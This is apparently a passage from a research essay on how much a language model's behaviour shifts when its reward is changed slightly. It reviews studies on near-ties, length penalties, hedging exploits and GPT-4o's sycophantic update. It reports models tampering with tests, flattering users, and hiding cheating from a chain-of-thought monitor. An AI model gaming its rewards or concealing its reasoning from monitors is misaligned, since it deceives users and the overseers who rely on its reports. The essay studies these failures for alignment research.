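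Ties matter only if a refit breaks them. When a developer corrects a faulty checker, the reward of an affected answer changes by a full point. The policy can't move by more than 1 in total variation distance, so it moves by at most 1 per unit of reward change. The policy is highly sensitive only when a small change breaks a tie. Such changes include the tiny bonuses and penalties that developers use as tie-breakers, and noise in a learned reward model that scores all the correct answers almost equally.

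### Near-ties from wider search

The gaps can depend on how widely a system searches as well as on the task. A more capable system may consider more candidate answers, and the best two of a thousand candidates may be closer in reward than the best two of ten. This would make an exact optimizer more sensitive to reward changes without any change in temperature.

*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) derives how the gap between the two highest random draws depends on the number of draws, to explain why prices can stay high in markets with many firms. If a customer values each firm's product at random, the customer's favourite firm can charge extra, up to the difference in value between its product and the runner-up. If we treat the rewards of N candidates as independent draws, the expected gap between the top two is 1/(N + 1) for rewards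 uniform between 0 and 1, about 1/√(2 ln N) standard deviations for Gaussian rewards, and the same for every N for exponential rewards.

| Candidates | Uniform | Gaussian (approximate) | Exponential with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.19 | 1 |

The result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare in the upper tail of the distribution. A uniform distribution has a hard ceiling, so a wide search finds many candidates just below it. With a long enough upper tail, as in the lognormal distribution, the gap between the best candidate and the next best grows as the search widens, so near-ties become less common.

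The average sensitivity depends on the density at zero of the gap between the top two draws, not on the expected gap. The work of Gabaix and colleagues provides this density too, because the markup in one of their pricing models is its reciprocal. A firm with many nearly indifferent customers loses more of them when it raises its price, so its markup is lower. With Gaussian draws, increasing the number of firms from 10 to 1,000 roughly halves the markup, so the density of near-ties roughly doubles. With a million firms, the markup is about a third of its value with 10, so the density roughly triples. With uniform draws, the density equals the number of firms, N, so it rises a hundredfold from 10 firms to 1,000.

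A slight change of target reversed the outcome of a long run in Garrabrant's search, but that search drew uniform random numbers. Among the common distributions that Gabaix and colleagues list, the uniform produces near-ties at the fastest-growing rate as the search widens. With Gaussian rewards, a much wider search would add only modestly to the sensitivity. A reward model that caps its scores may be closer to the uniform case, but a cap doesn't guarantee this, since the markup for one bounded distribution in their list falls only as 1/(ln N)².

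The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent. A language model's best candidates are often variants of the same answer, and switching between two paraphrases hardly changes the data that the overseer collects. The effect therefore depends on the gap between the scores of the best plain answer and the best flattering one. If both kinds of answer have the same maximum score, a wide enough search brings both close to it, and the gap becomes small. If flattering answers have a higher maximum, a wider search eventually finds one that scores clearly above every plain answer. Small corrections to the reward then have little effect on the policy, and the overseer needs a large one to remove the flattery.

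## What happened when reward signals were changed

A direct test of the low-temperature claim would apply the same small reward change to policies that differ in optimization strength and capability, and measure how much each one's behaviour changes. An experimenter could add δ to a reward model's score for every flattering response, so the size of the change is known exactly. For each of several KL coefficients and base model sizes, she would train one policy on the old reward and one on the new, starting from the same model, and compare how often the two flatter on a fixed set of prompts. The difference between their flattery rates can't exceed the average total variation distance between the two policies, so it gives a lower bound on how much behaviour changed.

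Varying δ and λ separately would show which kind of response she is seeing. If an exact optimizer is breaking ties, halving δ leaves the shift the same. If the policy responds as steeply as the worst-case bound allows, the shift halves when δ is halved and doubles when λ is doubled, until it levels off. If near-ties are rare, the shift halves when δ is halved but stops growing once λ is high. Training is random, so two runs on the same reward end up somewhat different. She therefore needs repeated runs with the reward unchanged as a baseline, and should count only movement beyond it.

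### A slight change to one of three reward models

The experiment closest to this design is Xu's, which trained a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two versions, Model-1 and Model-2, had the same training data in the same proportions and differed only in a "slight" modification to the safety reward model. Their scores differed considerably on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data. Xu takes this as strong evidence that a small reward change can shift the final policy.

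Xu does not give the size of the modification, so nobody can calculate an effective sensitivity from the result. Xu also reports no repeated runs, so random variation in training could explain some of the gap between Model-1 and Model-2. Every run used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the results don't show whether a larger coefficient would have reduced the gap.

Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its scores also differed a lot from Model-1's. These prompts may well be near-ties, because there are reasons both to refuse and to help. But removing them changes the data rather than the reward, and without repeated runs the difference could again be partly noise.

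Xu is more cautious about an experiment by Liang and colleagues, where removing one dataset from a training mixture changed performance on several tests. Nobody knows whether removing it changed the reward a little or a lot, so Xu calls the result suggestive. The same doubt applies to the modified safety reward model, and Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

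### A penalty of 0.0003 per token

Xu presents length control as an example of a small extra reward term breaking ties between correct answers and reshaping behaviour. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. Each prompt specified how many tokens the model should think for, between 100 and 4,000. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each token above or below the target subtracted 0.0003. After 700 training steps, the average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems and within 20–40% on less familiar tasks.

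The penalty is small per token but adds up over a response. Missing the length target by about 3,300 tokens loses as much reward as a wrong answer. Missing it by only 100 tokens loses 0.03, which would change the log odds by 30 in a Boltzmann policy with Xu's KL coefficient of 0.001. A smooth policy at that temperature would also follow the length target closely, so the result does not require a discontinuous jump.

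Aggarwal and Welleck used the same penalty weight throughout, so their experiment can't show how the model's behaviour depends on that weight. They obtained a smooth trade-off between length and accuracy by changing the target length in the prompt of a trained model, not by retraining it on a new reward. Longer training brought output lengths closer to the target, as one would expect if more optimization makes behaviour follow the reward more closely.

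In the original results, the model with length control was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model trained without length targets, though Xu describes the control as not reducing reasoning performance. Training the model for another 120 steps with a different reward, which favoured shorter correct answers and penalized overruns gradually, removed this difference. The retrained model sometimes needed only half as many tokens. This shows that brief retraining can change behaviour substantially, but the change in reward was again large.

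*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a dose-response experiment because it varies the penalty. In one of its methods, a correct answer earns

1 − α × f(length),

where f rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer earns nothing. For α below 1, the penalty can therefore never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, so it acts purely as a tie-breaker between correct answers. Across policies trained with different methods and penalty strengths, accuracy often rose with length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell. The relevant slope for the low-temperature claim is different, namely the change in length per unit change in α.

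According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a length penalty can make accuracy collapse suddenly as responses get shorter, often early in training. This collapse happens over time while the reward stays fixed, so it would be evidence of a discontinuous response to the reward only if a slightly smaller penalty prevented it.

### Weak graders and hidden cheating

In OpenAI's coding experiments, the reasoning model o3-mini learned to tamper with tests when a weak grader checked only whether its programs passed them. Xu reports that cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. The model did not learn to cheat when a strong grader penalized tampering. The original study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), reports that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to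 broad misalignment, meaning malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

Ordinary reward misspecification is enough to explain this. Tampering earned full marks from the weak grader and a penalty from the strong one, so the two rewards differed greatly. If tampering is easier than solving the problem, almost any optimizer trained with the weak grader will learn to tamper, including a Boltzmann policy at a moderate temperature. The cheating also increased progressively over training. Xu likewise explains this case as a rational response to an incomplete reward, without using the discontinuity theorem.

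Xu uses the theorem to explain a follow-up experiment by Baker and colleagues. They added a penalty whenever a monitor detected cheating in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model then solved more problems honestly than before, but when it cheated, its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu sees this as an abrupt switch from open to hidden cheating. Xu concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown and may have been large, but argues that its direction matters more.

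The direction of a reward change determines the outcome regardless of its size only for an exact optimizer whose best options are tied. There is some reason to expect a tie here, because open and hidden cheating both pass the tests and so earned the same reward before the penalty. But a smooth policy would also have switched if the penalty was large. If a Boltzmann policy with λ = 10 starts with the two kinds of cheating equally common, a penalty of 0.01 on open cheating raises the hidden share only to 52%, while a penalty of 1 raises it to nearly 100%. An exact optimizer switches completely in both cases, so repeating the experiment with several sizes of penalty would show which kind of policy better explains the result.

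Two other cases in Xu's review compare a model before and after training, rather than under two different rewards. Fu and colleagues found that training for correct reasoning weakened instruction-following. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 14% to 28%, while the share of responses that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16% to 10%. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, but lowered true performance by 1.8 points. In both cases the reward omitted or misjudged something important, and gradual optimization would be enough to produce the result.

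### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*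 says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This is consistent with a threshold, but also with smooth effects that added up. Suppose a plain answer leads a flattering one by 0.1 in reward, and three changes each reduce the lead by 0.04. At λ = 100, one change leaves the plain answer with a 99.8% share, but all three leave it with 12%. At λ = 10, the share falls from 73% to 65% with one change and to 45% with all three. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or the rate of sycophancy after each change, so it isn't enough to tell which pattern is closer to what happened.

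The case is better evidence about detection. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. An overseer in a refitting loop could also miss a large change if her tests don't measure it.

### A known flaw and two KL penalties

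Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, deliberately built a flaw into two reward models. Most of the training comparisons paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The rest paired a confident response with an equally correct or equally incorrect one that was hedged with words such as "possibly". These comparisons taught the reward models to prefer the hedged response, and they made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for the other. The researchers then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three runs per setting.

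With both reward models, correctness improved at first and later declined. At 10% the decline was mild, but at 20% the language model hedged heavily and did much worse on the task. Answering a riddle about a casino, it hedged a little after 32 training steps, and by step 112 it repeated "possibly" throughout. Longer training on a fixed flawed reward therefore made the exploit more extreme.

The policy's responses became less correct as they hedged more, so the flaw did more than break ties, which would have changed only the style of the responses. Two doses are also too few to distinguish a steep slope from a jump, and the percentages describe the reward model's training data, not the resulting change in its scores.

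The same study comes closest to testing optimization strength, because it combines a reward change with two KL coefficients. The researchers showed that reward models often score equally good answers very differently. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, received −18.8. To remove such differences, they ran the reward model four times on each response with small random disturbances, used the variation to group responses whose scores were too close to tell apart, and replaced each score with its group's rank.

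They trained policies on the original and grouped rewards from four reward models, with three runs per combination. The table shows how much grouping changed the average score on MATH, a mathematics test.

| Reward model | KL coefficient 0.01 (λ = 100) | KL coefficient 0.05 (λ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Skywork V2 | −2.3 | −18.2 |
| GRM | +6.4 | +0.5 |
| ArmoRM | +18.9 | +24.3 |

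If lower temperatures amplified the response, the changes should be larger in the middle column. They are for Skywork V1 and GRM, but not for the other two. The results for those two are unreliable because some runs failed badly, for example by answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. One failed run accounts for most of the drop of 18.2. Grouping is also a large change to the reward, the training algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, and behaviour can change without affecting the test score. So the results neither confirm nor refute the predicted effect of λ.

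Grouping itself could make a refitting loop more or less sensitive. A small score change that keeps a response in its group leaves the reward the same, but an equally small change can move a response near the edge of a group up a whole rank.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Training a reward model with a different random seed can change the reward unintentionally. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared 25 reward models that performed almost equally well on data like their training data but whose scores diverged on other data. When the models scored responses from policies trained with RLHF to summarize text, two models agreed much less if they came from different pretraining runs than if they came from the same one.

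Strong optimization moves a policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and reward models of similar accuracy disagree most on such responses. When a reward model is refit repeatedly, the change in reward from one refit to the next, δ, may therefore grow with optimization strength even if the policy's sensitivity per unit of δ stays the same. The study measured disagreement between reward models but not this sensitivity, which would also require training a policy on each reward model and comparing how the policies behave.

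Later researchers mostly asked whether combining reward models prevents reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this work. Combining scores cautiously can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially when the human judgements contain errors, and combinations work better when their members come from different pretraining runs. But combining models doesn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some flaws. In a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, perhaps because they all came from the same language model. Two reward models that agree about a response may therefore both be wrong, and refitting them on new human judgements could still change the response's score sharply.

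### What repeated refitting does to a trained policy

The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues is also relevant to how readily a trained policy responds to a new reward. When training continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to the fall in entropy during prolonged training.

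This fits the earlier calculation in which longer training slows a policy's response to the next reward. A policy that has almost stopped producing some responses rarely generates the examples it would need to learn from. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

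Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of scores from each round's reward model with the distribution of true scores. The difference shrank at first as the policy moved toward responses like those in the reward model's training data, then grew as the policy drifted further. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first. The pattern supports the idea that stronger optimization leaves larger errors for the next refit to correct, and later rounds appear to reduce those errors.

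The experiments used two sizes of reward model, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the larger one gave better results. They used only one policy model, with 410 million parameters, and one KL coefficient, 0.0001.

### Capability under a fixed reward

Other studies vary capability but keep the reward the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments, varying model size, training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned higher measured reward but lower true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed qualitatively at a capability threshold and true reward dropped sharply.

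Such a threshold could be where the best exploit an agent can carry out starts to earn more than honest behaviour. At the threshold, the two would earn nearly the same, so a small reward change could also switch the agent's behaviour. For an agent well beyond the threshold, the exploit would earn clearly more, and a small correction would do little. Sensitivity would then peak near the threshold instead of rising steadily with capability. Pan and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments changed the agents and not the rewards.

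The evidence on language models is mixed. Wolf and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the size of the policy model did not affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve. Fu and colleagues found that training for reasoning reduced strict instruction-following by 5.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 0.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. For the mathematics versions of the same models, the losses were 1.9 and 1.0 points respectively. On a looser measure that gives credit for meeting some of the constraints, the larger mathematics model lost less than the smaller one.

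The starting policy can matter as much as size. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance and code. The model became more misaligned on unrelated questions as training continued, and the effect was substantially stronger in a version without safety training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples of bad answers, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own responses. A test of the effect of capability would therefore have to use base models that are equally likely to show the behaviour at the start, or correct for the difference.

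### Which parts of the claim have direct tests

Nair's experiment directly confirmed, in small agents without retraining, that the mapping from action scores to probabilities becomes steeper in proportion to λ. Several studies show that changing a reward and retraining can change behaviour a great deal. In the hedging experiment, an exploit grew with training time under a fixed reward.

None of these studies measures how far retrained policies move after the same small reward change at several values of λ, or in models of different capability. They also don't show that a trained language model responds discontinuously to the reward, which would require shrinking the reward change and finding that the shift in behaviour stays the same size. The number of near-ties under real reward models is also unknown, although the Wimbledon scores suggest that exact ties are uncommon when a learned model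 does the scoring.

This kind of test would be practical for small models. It would take 180 training runs to cover three reward settings (unchanged, δ and 2δ), four KL coefficients and three model sizes, with five repeats of each combination. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with eight repeats for most of their designs, or 32 training runs per design. The experimenter would need to keep the reward scale fixed within batches, so that the KL coefficient sets λ, and check that each policy had nearly stopped changing. Testing the most capable models would probably require their developers' involvement, because they control the reward signals and the training.
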